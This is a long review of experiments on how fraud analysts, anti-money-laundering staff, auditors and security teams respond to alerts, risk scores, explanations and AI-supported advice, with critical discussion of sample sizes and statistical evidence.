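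The score's clearest benefit was speed, saving 28 seconds per payment. Of those, 22 seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes. Without those added minutes, the analysts spent about 44 seconds on a payment with the data alone, 38 with the score, and between 42 and 49 with the score and a real explanation. The saving therefore depends heavily on how long a senior analyst actually takes to review an escalated payment.

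Real explanations slowed the analysts down compared with the score alone and did not improve their decisions, but they did make the analysts feel better informed. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They could also tell that the sham explanations were poor, and rated the information on the screen much lower when one was present, although the payment data and score were still there. But the merchant lost no more money with the sham explanations than with the real ones. A firm that asked its analysts whether explanations helped would probably get a favourable but misleading answer.

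Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the results with sham explanations as very similar to the rest. The money lost was similar, but analysts caught only 29.9% of frauds when the explanations listed irrelevant facts, compared with 49.3% when they saw only the score. Each condition contained about 75 frauds, so a difference this large would be unusual by chance in a single comparison. With so many comparisons, though, one or two are likely to look striking by chance.

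### Why the two experiments disagree about scores

The different fraud rates explain little of the disagreement between the two experiments. If the analysts in the first experiment had kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate when 15% of payments were fraudulent, their accuracy with the data alone would have been 77%, almost exactly what the second experiment found. With the score, it would have been 72%, but the second experiment found 82%. Expecting too little fraud can't fully explain the disagreement either, because the analysts would have had the same wrong expectation before they saw the scores.

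Chance may account for much of the rest. The first experiment had only about 200 decisions at each of the first two stages, and it provided weak evidence that the score did harm.

Neither experiment found reliable evidence that explanations improved decisions. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described that study as having found a significant gain.

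### What three analysts can establish

In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned payments to conditions, so the conditions should have been about equally difficult. There were only three analysts, too few to divide into groups as well. The experiments can therefore show how these three people responded, but not whether most fraud analysts would respond the same way. The merchant had no other analysts to recruit, so the sample was complete for that workplace.

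The order of the stages is a bigger problem. All three analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the score, and then with explanations, so the effect of the score is mixed up with the effect of practice. In the second experiment, the share of payments they approved rose from 72% to 81% when the score appeared. It was between 82% and 85% with real explanations and reached 86% with the sham ones, which came last. The analysts may have been responding to what was on the screen, but they may also have learned that most payments were genuine, or become more willing to approve, as people do when targets are rare.

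The finding of "no significant difference" in the money lost also doesn't rule out a useful effect. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* and published margins of error. From these, one can estimate that SHAP explanations might have cut the loss by about a quarter, or raised it by more than a third, without the experiment detecting either.

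Martin and colleagues also replaced the analysts with statistical models trained to spot fraud from the same information. The models did no better with explanations than without them, allowing for the margin of error. That makes sense, because the software bases its explanations on payment details already on the screen. An explanation can direct an analyst's attention, but it can't add new information, such as a cardholder's recent report that the card was stolen. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for information that would be new to them, such as how accurate similar explanations had been on past payments.

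The payments in these experiments also came mostly from the middle band, so their scores were close together. A score that helps analysts little within this band may still be very useful for identifying which payments belong in it. A bank also cannot use these results to predict what would happen if it showed scores to analysts who review a much wider range of alerts.

### Newer trials of AI-written evidence

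Recent software can produce a written case instead of a list of facts, and one trial found large benefits. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes how 14 analysts at two provincial securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to use their standard tools alone or with an AI-generated evidence report. Analysts with the reports had 28.3 percentage points higher sensitivity and finished 43.1% faster, with no significant change in their false positive rate.

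The analysts particularly valued having evidence about each of a company's claims instead of one verdict on the whole document. This evidence is more specific than a list of facts that affected a score, which may be why the reports worked better. But the comparison group received neither the software's findings nor its evidence, so the trial can't separate the value of the explanation from that of the detector.

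According to the paper, 92.9% of the analysts who received reports found them useful. That is 13 out of 14, and no smaller group could produce that percentage, but the whole trial had only 14 analysts. Perhaps all of them used the reports at some point, or the percentage is wrong. Either way, the result needs repeating with more people before a regulator relies on it.

The other recent study of anti-money-laundering staff provides less evidence about their decisions. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three analysts spent a month using software that finds money mules (people who pass criminal money through their own accounts) and explains in writing why each one looks suspicious. Over 89% of its alerts proved worthwhile, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules, although even 61% is far above the few per cent usually quoted for money-laundering alerts. The analysts said the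 written explanations made alerts easier to assess and helped them pick out risky accounts that had moved little money so far. But the software also chose different alerts from the old rules, so the improvement does not measure the effect of the explanations.

For *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated suspicious activity reports that an AI system had drafted. They gave the drafts 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved. The 61% is an average of their opinions, since nobody timed their work with and without a draft. The experiments on card payments are a reason to treat such opinions with some caution.

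Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, compared AI-assisted with manual work by 52 staff at a Georgian bank. The five tasks included analysing foreign-language contracts and tracing company ownership. The dissertation's abstract describes two randomly assigned groups, but its analysis uses paired tests, which compare the same people under two conditions. The comparison is hard to interpret until this discrepancy is resolved.

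Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*, propose an experiment that would separately vary a fraud detector's accuracy and whether it gives explanations. Most of these trials combine the two. The experiment would measure trust, but recording what people do with each case would be more informative, because the card-payment analysts became more confident without making better decisions.

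### House rules in a bank

The card-payment analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers often change what they expect of analysts. During a sales rush such as Black Friday, analysts may have to work at a different speed. In an anti-money-laundering unit, the rules are more formal and may influence staff more than anything on the screen does.

Ogbeide (2023), in *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment*, ran five one-question online polls that drew 1,497 people with some responsibility for assessing money-laundering risk. One poll asked what most influenced the quality of their decisions. Of the 344 people who answered, 54% chose their organisation's policy, 36% chose legislation and 8% chose personal factors.

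Another poll asked how people could tell that the risk they perceived matched the real one. Of 477 respondents, 47% chose compliance with regulations and 40% chose compliance with internal policy, so 87% judged their accuracy by whether they had followed the rules. One reason may be that they seldom learn whether a customer was laundering money. But the poll did not list finding out the truth as an option, so anyone who wanted to give that answer had to choose "something else".

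In a third poll, 64% of respondents chose a valid passport as the most useful information for knowing a customer, and 20% chose a tax number. Ogbeide had expected tax information to do better because it gives some idea of a person's income. A passport establishes who the customer is, which satisfies a rule, but it reveals very little about where the money came from.

These polls do not prove that staff have stopped thinking for themselves. A good policy may contain better judgment than most individuals would exercise alone, and following it helps a bank treat similar customers alike. The polls were also voluntary and offered only a few fixed answers.

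Ogbeide also interviewed nine experts from six countries, and their accounts come closer to showing how fear affects decisions. One said he would report a transaction unless he was fully convinced it was genuine, even without a direct link to money laundering, because that was safer with the regulator. Another would send the regulator a case that still seemed suspicious and leave it to complete the investigation. A third said that when she decided not to report, she put a document on the customer's file listing every check she had made, so clearing a customer seems to require justification, at least at her bank.

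Defensive reporting means reporting a weak suspicion mainly to protect oneself or one's employer. Nine interviews suggest that a reviewer might follow a procedure she privately doubts because she can defend a decision that followed the rules, even if it turns out badly. They can't establish how common defensive reporting is.

### Experts, students and court verdicts

*The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts recognise money laundering better than beginners. It compared 80 bank staff, who had spent an average of 6.7 years in anti-money-laundering roles, with 75 postgraduate business students with no experience of the work. Everyone read 12 short cases based on real transactions and decided whether each was likely to lead to a conviction. Six of the cases had ended in one.

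In one case, a man paid $90,000 in cash into a new account on two occasions and then sent $95,000 to someone in the United Arab Emirates. The bank's checks had traced the money to property sales. Two-thirds of the experts expected a conviction, but he was not convicted. In another case, a car dealer bought a luxury car partly with a loan. He had bought six others that way in five years, repaying each loan early in cash. The court convicted him, as 56% of the experts expected.

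The experts were right 50.1% of the time and the students 51.2%, a difference that was not significant. When the results were averaged by case, the experts showed no ability to tell the cases that ended in a conviction from those that did not. They predicted a conviction in 66.3% of the first group and 66.0% of the second. For students the figures were 68.9% and 66.4%.

They were also too confident. On average they were 69% sure of their answers, and when they were completely certain they were right only about 65% of the time. According to the thesis, the researchers had removed participants who claimed complete certainty on more than nine of the 12 cases, so the published figures may understate the overconfidence.

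The experts did significantly worse than the students on only one case, a business that transferred money to Pakistan. Just 24% of the experts correctly expected no conviction, compared with 44% of the students. Pakistan was then on an international standard-setter's list of countries with weak controls, and Ogbeide suggests that this biased the experts. House rules commonly treat such countries as high-risk. The idea is plausible, but it is based on a single case, and one significant result in 12 comparisons is not very surprising.

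The experiment is harder than it looks and may test the wrong skill. A bank has to report a reasonable suspicion, not predict a verdict, and a court may acquit because the prosecution lacks evidence that the bank never sees. Transactions that ended in a trial had presumably looked suspicious to somebody, so an expert who wanted to report all 12 might have been doing her job properly, but she would have scored only 50%. The results are good evidence that experts can't predict convictions from a short summary, but much weaker evidence that they can't recognise a transaction worth reporting.

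### Who is punished for what

On the threshold measure used earlier, the bank experts scored −0.42, a clear leaning towards suspicion. The experienced auditors who judged chief executives' answers without special instruction scored 0.57, so they leaned away from suspicion. Half of the cases were bad in both experiments, so the true rate of wrongdoing can't explain the difference. But the two groups answered different questions, and only the auditors knew the rate.

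The penalties in the two jobs fit the pattern. An auditor who suspects an honest client soon loses time and goodwill. In a bank, failing to report can bring a fine or end a career, while a needless report does little harm to the person who files it. The customer usually doesn't learn of the report and so can't complain, whereas an audit client knows when its auditor starts asking awkward questions.

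A bank investigator can have sensible reasons to report more cases than is good for the public. Suppose that each report costs him $100 in effort, and that failing to report a real launderer would cost him $10,000. He gains by reporting any case with more than a 1% chance of being real laundering. If each report also costs the police and innocent customers $400, and stopping a launderer is worth $10,000 to the public, only cases above 5% are worth reporting. He will therefore file many reports, on cases between 1% and 5%, that the public would be better off without. The amounts are invented, but the incentive to over-report exists whenever other people bear most of the cost of a false report.

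The experiment does not confirm this explanation, because the students, whom no regulator had ever threatened, leaned towards suspicion slightly more than the experts did (−0.46). The task itself may have made both groups lean this way, since each case described unusual movements of money and everyone was told to act as an anti-money-laundering expert. The evidence that bank staff report out of fear comes from the interviews.

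The American banks surveyed in 2017 filed only about four reports for every 100 alerts, so bank staff do not treat everything as suspicious. The same bank can be too quick both to dismiss alerts and to report them. A first-level analyst with a long queue may close alerts quickly because her manager counts how many she closes, while an investigator at the same bank may report every doubtful case that reaches him.

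## Does it matter who or what produced the alert?

Auditors often deal with alerts from tests they did not build. A senior who joins an audit takes over her predecessor's tests, and in some firms a central team runs the software and passes on the unusual items. Several experiments have kept the evidence the same and changed only what auditors believed about the person or system that produced it.

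### The same red flag in a colleague's test

In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) asked 173 audit seniors from four firms in the Netherlands to decide whether a sporting goods division's reported sales looked right. Most of them had five graphs. Four were consistent with the growth in sales, but the fifth showed that non-financial measures such as the number of employees had fallen sharply. Everyone was under pressure because, in the case, the budget was almost spent and the client's filing deadline was close.

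The researchers asked one group of seniors to plan the graphs, told them they had already spent 20 hours on the work, and had them draw one graph in a spreadsheet, which took five to ten minutes. That graph did not contain the red flag. They told a second group that a colleague had developed the graphs. They told a third group the same and gave it the colleague's memo, which listed the data, the graphs and the 20 hours spent on them. A fourth group had the figures but no graphs. All the seniors with graphs used the same five.

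| | Inherited | Inherited with memo | Developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of seniors | 34 | 70 | 35 |
| Asked for more testing | 26% | 34% | 54% |
| Asked for work aimed at the red flag | 6% | 21% | 20% |
| Would tell the manager about the red flag | 21% | 44% | 31% |
| Did at least one of the previous two | 21% | 47% | 37% |
| Named the red flag when asked later | 29% | 46% | 31% |

The seniors who had developed the graphs were twice as likely to ask for more testing as those who had inherited them. The gap was 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 50 points, so its direction is fairly certain, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

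Much of the extra testing seems to have been unrelated to the red flag. Only seven of the 19 developers who asked for more work, and two of the nine inheritors who did, described work aimed at the fall in the non-financial measures. On this stricter measure the two groups differ by only five people, though some seniors may have had the red flag in mind without writing it down.

According to NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 54% of the developers asked for more work and also went to their manager or the client. The working paper reports these measures separately, and only 37% of developers planned to follow up on the red flag or tell their manager about it.

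The strength of the evidence for the memo also depends on the measure. The memo raised the share asking for more testing from 26% to 34%, which Brazel called "substantially better" in the press release. That difference was not statistically significant. The working paper gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.21, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points lower with the memo to 26 points higher. The memo did significantly increase the share who would follow up the red flag or tell the manager, from 21% to 47%.

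The seniors without graphs did best on that combined measure, at 53%. They spent longer on the data than the developers (12.6 minutes compared with 8.9) and opened the underlying figures more often. An inherited graph may therefore be worse than no graph, perhaps because people look at it instead of the figures. But the seniors without graphs were not significantly more likely than the inheritors to ask for more testing.

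### What psychological ownership explains

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between developers and inheritors to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. People can develop this feeling by controlling a thing, getting to know it well or putting effort into it. They tend to take care of what they feel they own, so an auditor who feels a test is hers should be less willing to leave its red flags unexplained.

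The developers rated their sense of ownership at 4.7 out of 10, and the inheritors at 3.6 (p = 0.06). Seniors who felt more ownership were also more likely to ask for more testing. The researchers combined these two links in a mediation analysis, the method Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer used in the rewards experiment, and found a significant effect through ownership. By the working paper's coefficients, however, ownership accounts for only about a fifth of the difference between the groups. The seniors also rated their ownership after making their decisions, so asking for more testing may have made them feel more attached to the test.

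The experiment makes two other explanations less likely. Developers were no more confident than inheritors that the graphs were reliable, and both groups were about equally likely to name the red flag afterwards. The difference was therefore mainly in skeptical action rather than skeptical judgment.

The experiment did not test two other possible explanations. A senior who inherits a graph may assume that the colleague who drew it would have mentioned anything odd. The developers may also have felt more accountable for the result, because they had just thought about which data to use and the manager had given them the job personally.

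Ownership explains the memo's effect even less well, because the memo did not increase the seniors' sense of ownership overall. The researchers divided the seniors by their scores on an empathy questionnaire. Among those with higher scores, the memo raised the combined measure from 11% to 55%, but it made almost no difference among the rest. This could mean empathetic people share a colleague's attachment to a test, but the inherited group had only 34 people even before this split.

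A simpler possibility is that the memo worked by directing readers' attention. Before they saw the graphs, readers learned from the memo that one of them compared sales with non-financial measures. Seniors with the memo named the red flag more often than those without it (46% compared with 29%), but the difference was not significant.

A separate experiment gives the ownership theory some support. In *The Effects of Psychological Ownership on Specialists’ Judgments and Communication*, MBA students played specialists advising a team, and those who felt a stronger sense of ownership identified problems with an asset's valuation more often.

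Managers also respond to who produced an analysis. Li (2025), in *The human factor in the audit technology transformation*, found that superiors could rely less on a subordinate's data analytics if the subordinate had previously consulted specialists. NC State's *Study: Past Help Colors Perceptions of Auditors’ Tech Work* (2026) describes managers questioning the solo work of seniors with a history of consulting specialists. A senior could therefore ask for help with a tool, learn to use it well, and later find it harder to convince her manager that an alert matters.

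### When an AI system contradicts the client

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on machines as a source of audit evidence. The design and numbers below come from an earlier working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*.

The working paper analyses the answers of 170 seniors from the four largest accounting firms. Their imaginary client was a bank estimating its loan losses. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had set aside too little and overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices, but its managers did not want to change their estimate.

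Half of the seniors read that the firm's evidence came from its own valuation specialists, and the other half read that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence was identical, and both groups learned that the firm approved of the source. The researchers also varied how the bank valued the property behind its loans. In the structured version, the bank applied detailed market data in the same way to every loan. In the less structured version, its staff used their own judgment and various methods. Each senior then proposed a correction.

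| Average correction proposed ($ million) | Human specialists | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Structured method at the bank | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| Less structured method at the bank | 22.1 | 19.9 |

When the bank's method was structured, the seniors proposed 71% of the full correction if the evidence came from people, but only 40% if it came from the AI system. When the method was less structured, the source made no significant difference. The seniors therefore discounted the AI system mainly when the client's evidence looked strong.

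The seniors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its method was structured, regardless of who or what had produced the firm's figure. But this led to smaller corrections only when the firm's figure came from the AI system. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion changed how the seniors used the bank's evidence, but not their view of its quality.

The claim that structure makes aversion worse depends on excluding 29 seniors who could not correctly recall the source of the evidence or the bank's method. Without them, the source and the method had a significant joint effect (one-tailed p = 0.02). With all 199 seniors included, the p-value was 0.16. It is reasonable to exclude people who did not read the case properly, but the result needs to be replicated.

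The experiment also does not establish how large the correction should have been. The specialists and the AI system supplied the same evidence, so the seniors had no obvious reason to treat it differently, but they may have trusted the specialists too much as well as trusting the AI system too little. The bank's selective use of price indices suggests that a large correction was reasonable.

The seniors also believed that the bank's managers would be harder to persuade with evidence from an AI system, which could be a sensible reason to ask them for less. The result held after the researchers controlled for this belief, although a single rating may not fully measure it. Only 4% of the seniors had worked with AI on an audit, so the system's novelty may explain part of the effect.

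Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. Auditors, unlike the general public, have professional knowledge and a client who may object. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest that auditors use the source of evidence, human or non-human, as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence itself.

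### Describing the software differently

Auditors' reliance on software also depends on how their firm describes it. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, compared a static algorithm, which follows fixed rules, with a learning algorithm, which adjusts as new data arrive. Auditors might be expected to prefer the static algorithm because they have to document their reasons and it is more predictable.

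Earlier research suggested that people are less willing to use algorithms in unpredictable conditions. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which covers nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti argue that this is because each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. If a forecast is likely to be far off, people will accept a riskier and often less accurate method, such as human judgment, for the chance of being almost exactly right.

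Ulla and Commerford asked 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience to judge an oil and gas company's valuation of a drilling patent. The audit firm's software implied that the company should reduce its earnings by another $10.5 million. The patent's value depended on future gas prices. Some auditors saw forecasts that followed a steady path, and others saw forecasts that diverged widely, although the average forecast for each year was the same.

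When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed an average correction of $6.6 million if they believed the software could learn and $5.0 million if they believed it was static. When the forecasts were steady, the averages were $5.7 million and $6.7 million, a difference that was not significant.

In a second experiment, 145 people with business degrees took part online. Each estimated the patent's value, saw an estimate from the company's software that was always 20% lower, and could then revise their own. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the software:

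weight given to advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − software's estimate)

Someone who began at $10 million, saw an estimate of $8 million and settled on $8.5 million would score 0.75. The average score for the learning algorithm was also 0.75 when the forecasts diverged, compared with 0.63 for the static one. When the forecasts were steady, the scores were almost equal (0.62 and 0.64).

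Both experiments weakly support the idea that uncertainty increases people's preference for software that can learn. The one-tailed p-value for this pattern was 0.04 in each experiment. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09 for the auditors and 0.07 for the online participants.

The preference also arose in different ways, with uncertainty making the auditors rely less on the static algorithm and the online participants rely more on the learning one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that the online participants may have felt some ownership of their first estimates and resisted advice unless the software seemed well suited to the task. If so, ownership can make people more willing to follow up their own evidence but also less open to evidence from outside.

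Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results do not show whether describing software as able to learn would remove the aversion that Commerford and colleagues found. In Gies College of Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), Ulla said the way a firm describes its system can significantly influence how people rely on it. The description had this effect in her experiments even though the software's estimates were no better.

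Describing a tool favourably can also do harm. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment with 84 auditors, apparently the one Koreff and Perreault published in 2023. The auditors had to decide whether a client had overvalued one of its businesses, in a case containing errors that suggested it had. The researchers told them that the engagement partner thought earlier audits had been either too skeptical or not skeptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

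When auditors believed that the partner wanted less skepticism, those who thought their tool was sophisticated gave more weight to evidence supporting the client. When the partner wanted more skepticism, the tool's perceived sophistication made no difference. The researchers attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to unrelated ones. They suggest that believing the tool was sophisticated led auditors to expect a better evaluation for reaching the client's preferred conclusion. Accounting Today gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

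### Why experienced auditors resist AI-supported advice

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, argue that many experienced auditors discount AI-based advice more to protect their self-respect than because of the quality of the software. In their account, firms now praise digital skills that these auditors lack, and AI-based advice reminds them that their own expertise may be losing its value.

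In their first experiment, highly experienced auditors ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. The researchers asked each auditor to write about the importance of either their strongest or weakest skills. The auditors then assessed a client's discount rate, the percentage it used to convert future income into a present value. A human valuation specialist advised that the rate was too favourable to the client. The specialist had the same qualifications and reached the same conclusion in every version, but relied more heavily on AI in some.

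In one experiment, auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted a specialist's advice more, and thought the specialist less competent, when the advice relied heavily on AI. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did neither. In a second experiment, auditors who had reflected on their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than auditors in a neutral group.

The first experiment's result has another possible explanation. An auditor who has just written about her weak IT skills may remember that she cannot check the specialist's model, and it can be sensible to give less weight to evidence one cannot check. The second experiment is better evidence for the theory, because nobody had reminded the neutral group of its weaknesses. According to the abstract of the earlier working paper, *Coping with changing skill requirements*, auditors who had not reflected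 on their strengths thought less of specialists and their advice when the specialists relied more on AI.

Peecher and colleagues' article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. In their experiments, unlike Commerford and colleagues', a human specialist delivered the advice. If both results are right, an audit firm might not overcome the aversion by having a person present the AI system's findings.

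### Rejecting a warning and accepting a clean result

Algorithm aversion and over-reliance on software can occur in the same profession, and even in the same person. An auditor who wants to finish on time has a reason to doubt a tool's result when it contradicts the client's account, because following it up means more work and an awkward conversation. Accepting a clean result avoids both, so the same auditor also has a reason to trust the tool when it finds nothing wrong.

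Convenience alone does not explain the experiments' results. Following up the red flag would have taken inheritors as much work as developers, yet fewer inheritors did so. The source may matter because it helps auditors justify what they already want to do. It is easier to justify ignoring a warning by saying that the AI system does not understand the client's loans than by saying that the budget has run out. This would fit Commerford and colleagues' finding that seniors discounted the AI system only when the client's own method looked respectable, but the researchers did not test the seniors' motives.

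The experiment on sophisticated tools comes closest to a test, because the researchers randomly varied what the partner wanted. The tool's reputation affected auditors only when the partner wanted them to be less skeptical, as one would expect if they were using it to justify the easier conclusion. But the auditors were judging a client's valuation, and the experiment did not vary whether the tool gave a warning or a clean result.

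Some other evidence suggests that convenience is only one of several reasons auditors may discount software. Writing about their own strengths stopped auditors from discounting AI-based advice, even though it did not reduce their work or the risk of an argument with the client. The online participants in Ulla and Commerford's second experiment had no client to upset, but they still preferred the learning algorithm when prices were uncertain.

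There is less experimental evidence that auditors accept clean results too readily. Seethamraju and Hecimovic examined automation bias, complacency and loss of skill in audit work, and the precautions firms take against them. Their study was qualitative, so it describes these risks but cannot measure whether a clean result from software makes auditors check less.

An experiment could test whether auditors discount AI alerts because they distrust machines or because they want to avoid work. It would give auditors either a warning or a clean result, from either an AI system or a human specialist. Auditors who distrust machines should do more checking after a clean result from the AI system than after the same result from the specialist. Auditors who use the source as an excuse to avoid work should accept clean results from both equally readily, and discount the AI system only when it raises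 a warning.

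## What keeps reviewers investigating the alerts that matter?

An employer that wants its reviewers to take alerts seriously can improve the alerts, check what the reviewers miss, or change how the reviewers work. Consistent rewards and a colleague's memo, both described earlier, are examples of the third approach. Most research on improving alerts runs software on recorded or simulated data, without reviewers. Such studies can measure how many false alerts and true cases a filter removes, but not whether people investigate the remaining alerts more carefully.

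### Ranking alerts by risk

A security team that cannot read every alert has to decide which to read first. The obvious way is to rank them by severity, a level assigned to each detection rule by whoever wrote it. Risk-based alerting also takes into account what else is happening at the time. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in one day may mean that malware is sending out data.

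Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five clues to risk: severity, a burst of alerts, different kinds of alerts close together, rarity, and irregular timing. Every alert got a score between 0 and 1 on each clue, and a weighted average of the scores set the order of review. For each of eight datasets, the researchers used the weights that had worked best on the other seven.

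A team with time for only the top 10% of alerts would have missed one true alert in each of the two datasets where true alerts were rarest.

| | Network alerts | Windows alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9,186 | 1,819 |
| True alerts | 44 | 51 |
| True alerts in the top 10%, ranked by risk | 43 | 50 |
| True alerts in the top 10%, ranked by severity (average) | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| False alerts removed by the risk ranking | about 8,270 (90%) | about 1,640 (93%) |
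| Precision of the top 10%, ranked by risk | 4.7% | 27% |

Even after this large cut, about 95% of the remaining network alerts were false, so a reviewer who had stopped trusting the alerts would have little reason to trust them again.

The best version of the ranking has to wait about half an hour, because it scores each alert using the alerts that come after it as well as those before. Uetz and colleagues measured each ranking by the chance that it would place a random true alert above a random false one. Across the eight datasets, that chance averaged 92% with the delay, 75% without it, and 72% when alerts were ranked by severity alone. A team that needs an immediate ranking would therefore gain much less over severity alone on average, though the results varied a good deal between datasets.

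The method may also suit some attacks better than others. Variety received the most weight, averaging 44%, and bursts of alerts came second. Neither would help much with an attack that sets off a single alert, like the Exim attack that students often missed in the experiment by Rosso and colleagues. Rarity on its own did no better than chance, because attacks in several of the datasets set off many similar alerts. Auditors should be wary of borrowing these clues, since a manager can inflate profit with one false posting.

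Seven of the eight datasets came from simulated networks. The eighth recorded normal activity at a real company, but the researchers simulated the attack. One company that uses risk-based alerting reported that the share of its alerts that were true rose from 7% to 33%, and another reported that its alerts fell by a factor of 800. Uetz and colleagues treat these reports as anecdotes. The reports are also incomplete, because a team can raise precision by discarding true alerts along with false ones, as the earlier comparison of looser and stricter settings showed.

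### Language models that screen journal entries

Kadir and colleagues ran rule-based tests on 5,000 postings from a simulated ledger, and the tests flagged 942 harmless ones. They also gave the postings to several language models that they had not trained on the ledger. Each model received a posting, some statistics about the ledger, and the result from Isolation Forest, an older program that looks for records easy to separate from the rest. The model then had to label the posting as normal or anomalous and explain why.

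| | False alerts | Anomalies missed (of 50) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tests | 942 | 0 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest alone | 169 | 0 | 23% |
| Mistral 8B | 12 | 2 | 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 68 | 0 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 11 | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 466 | 0 | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 685 | 1 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 711 | 1 | 6% |

The precision figures here are calculated from the alert counts. Mistral 8B removed 930 of the rules' 942 false alerts, but it also removed two of the 50 anomalies. Gemma 7B removed 874 false alerts and kept all 50 anomalies. At the amounts used earlier, $200 per check and $10,000 per misstatement caught, Gemma 7B is the better choice. Its 56 extra false alerts cost $11,200 to check, while the two extra anomalies are worth $19,600 after the cost of checking them.

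A firm could not have picked either model by reputation or size. Mistral's larger model raised 59 times as many false alerts as its smaller one, and four of the six language models missed at least one anomaly that the simple rules caught. The results come from a ledger in which 1% of postings were anomalous. If only one posting in 1,000 were anomalous and Mistral 8B made errors at the same rates, its precision would fall from 80% to about 28%.

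Kadir and colleagues concluded from a second, real ledger that Isolation Forest's result was crucial for avoiding false alerts. When they left it out, Gemma 7B's false alerts rose from 32 to 1,973, although the published counts for that run include 300 more entries than those for the other runs. But the other two models they tested this way raised fewer false alerts without it. Since the labels for this ledger came from the rule-based tests, some of the "false" alerts may also have been real errors that those tests missed.

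No auditor used the models' output in either test. A written explanation for each flagged entry might help an auditor, but explanations made the fraud analysts described earlier feel better informed without improving their decisions.

### Why exclusions pile up

A team can also stop false alerts one cause at a time by adding exclusions, which prevent a rule from firing in particular circumstances. Sigma, a widely used public collection of security rules, has a rule that flags the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Microsoft's Defender antivirus removes and restores its own tasks when it upgrades, and each upgrade set off an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. The false alerts stopped, but the rule could no longer detect an attacker who deleted tasks through such an account.

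*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma's rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added. Among rules whose exclusions changed, 86% excluded more at the end than at the start.

Exclusions probably go unreviewed because people review a rule when its alerts bother them, and an exclusion stops those alerts. Adding an exclusion solves an immediate problem, but to remove one, a maintainer has to work out why it was added and whether the harmless cause still exists. If she gets it wrong, the unwanted alerts will return.

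Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers were quicker to remove the most dangerous exclusions, those on a rule that is the only one covering a type of attack. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 86% where other rules covered the same attack. With only 71 exclusions, the study could have missed a modest difference.

An old exclusion should stay if its harmless cause is still there, and the researchers did not link any of these exclusions to a missed attack. But many would be easy to exploit. An attacker could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that refer to a file's name or location by choosing a suitable filename, without any special access. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting a review with the exclusions that are both easy to satisfy and broad, about 12% of the total.

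Sigma's maintainers respond to complaints from many organisations, so a single company might manage its exclusions better or worse. The same thing could easily happen in an audit. If the garden centre's auditor tells the tool to ignore weekend entries, next year's auditor will see a shorter list and have no reason to ask whether the centre still opens at weekends. A firm could give every exclusion an expiry date, or keep a hidden list of suppressed entries and check a few each year.

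### AI agents that investigate first

An AI agent can investigate each alert before a person sees it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of agent on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company, 225 of them caused by attacks. Each agent could search the company's security records, then had to close the alert or send it to an analyst.

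Five common designs, all using the GPT-4.1 language model, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts and sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts to analysts. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. AIDA is more reliable mainly because it sends analysts the attacks that the other designs close, which also gives analysts more work.

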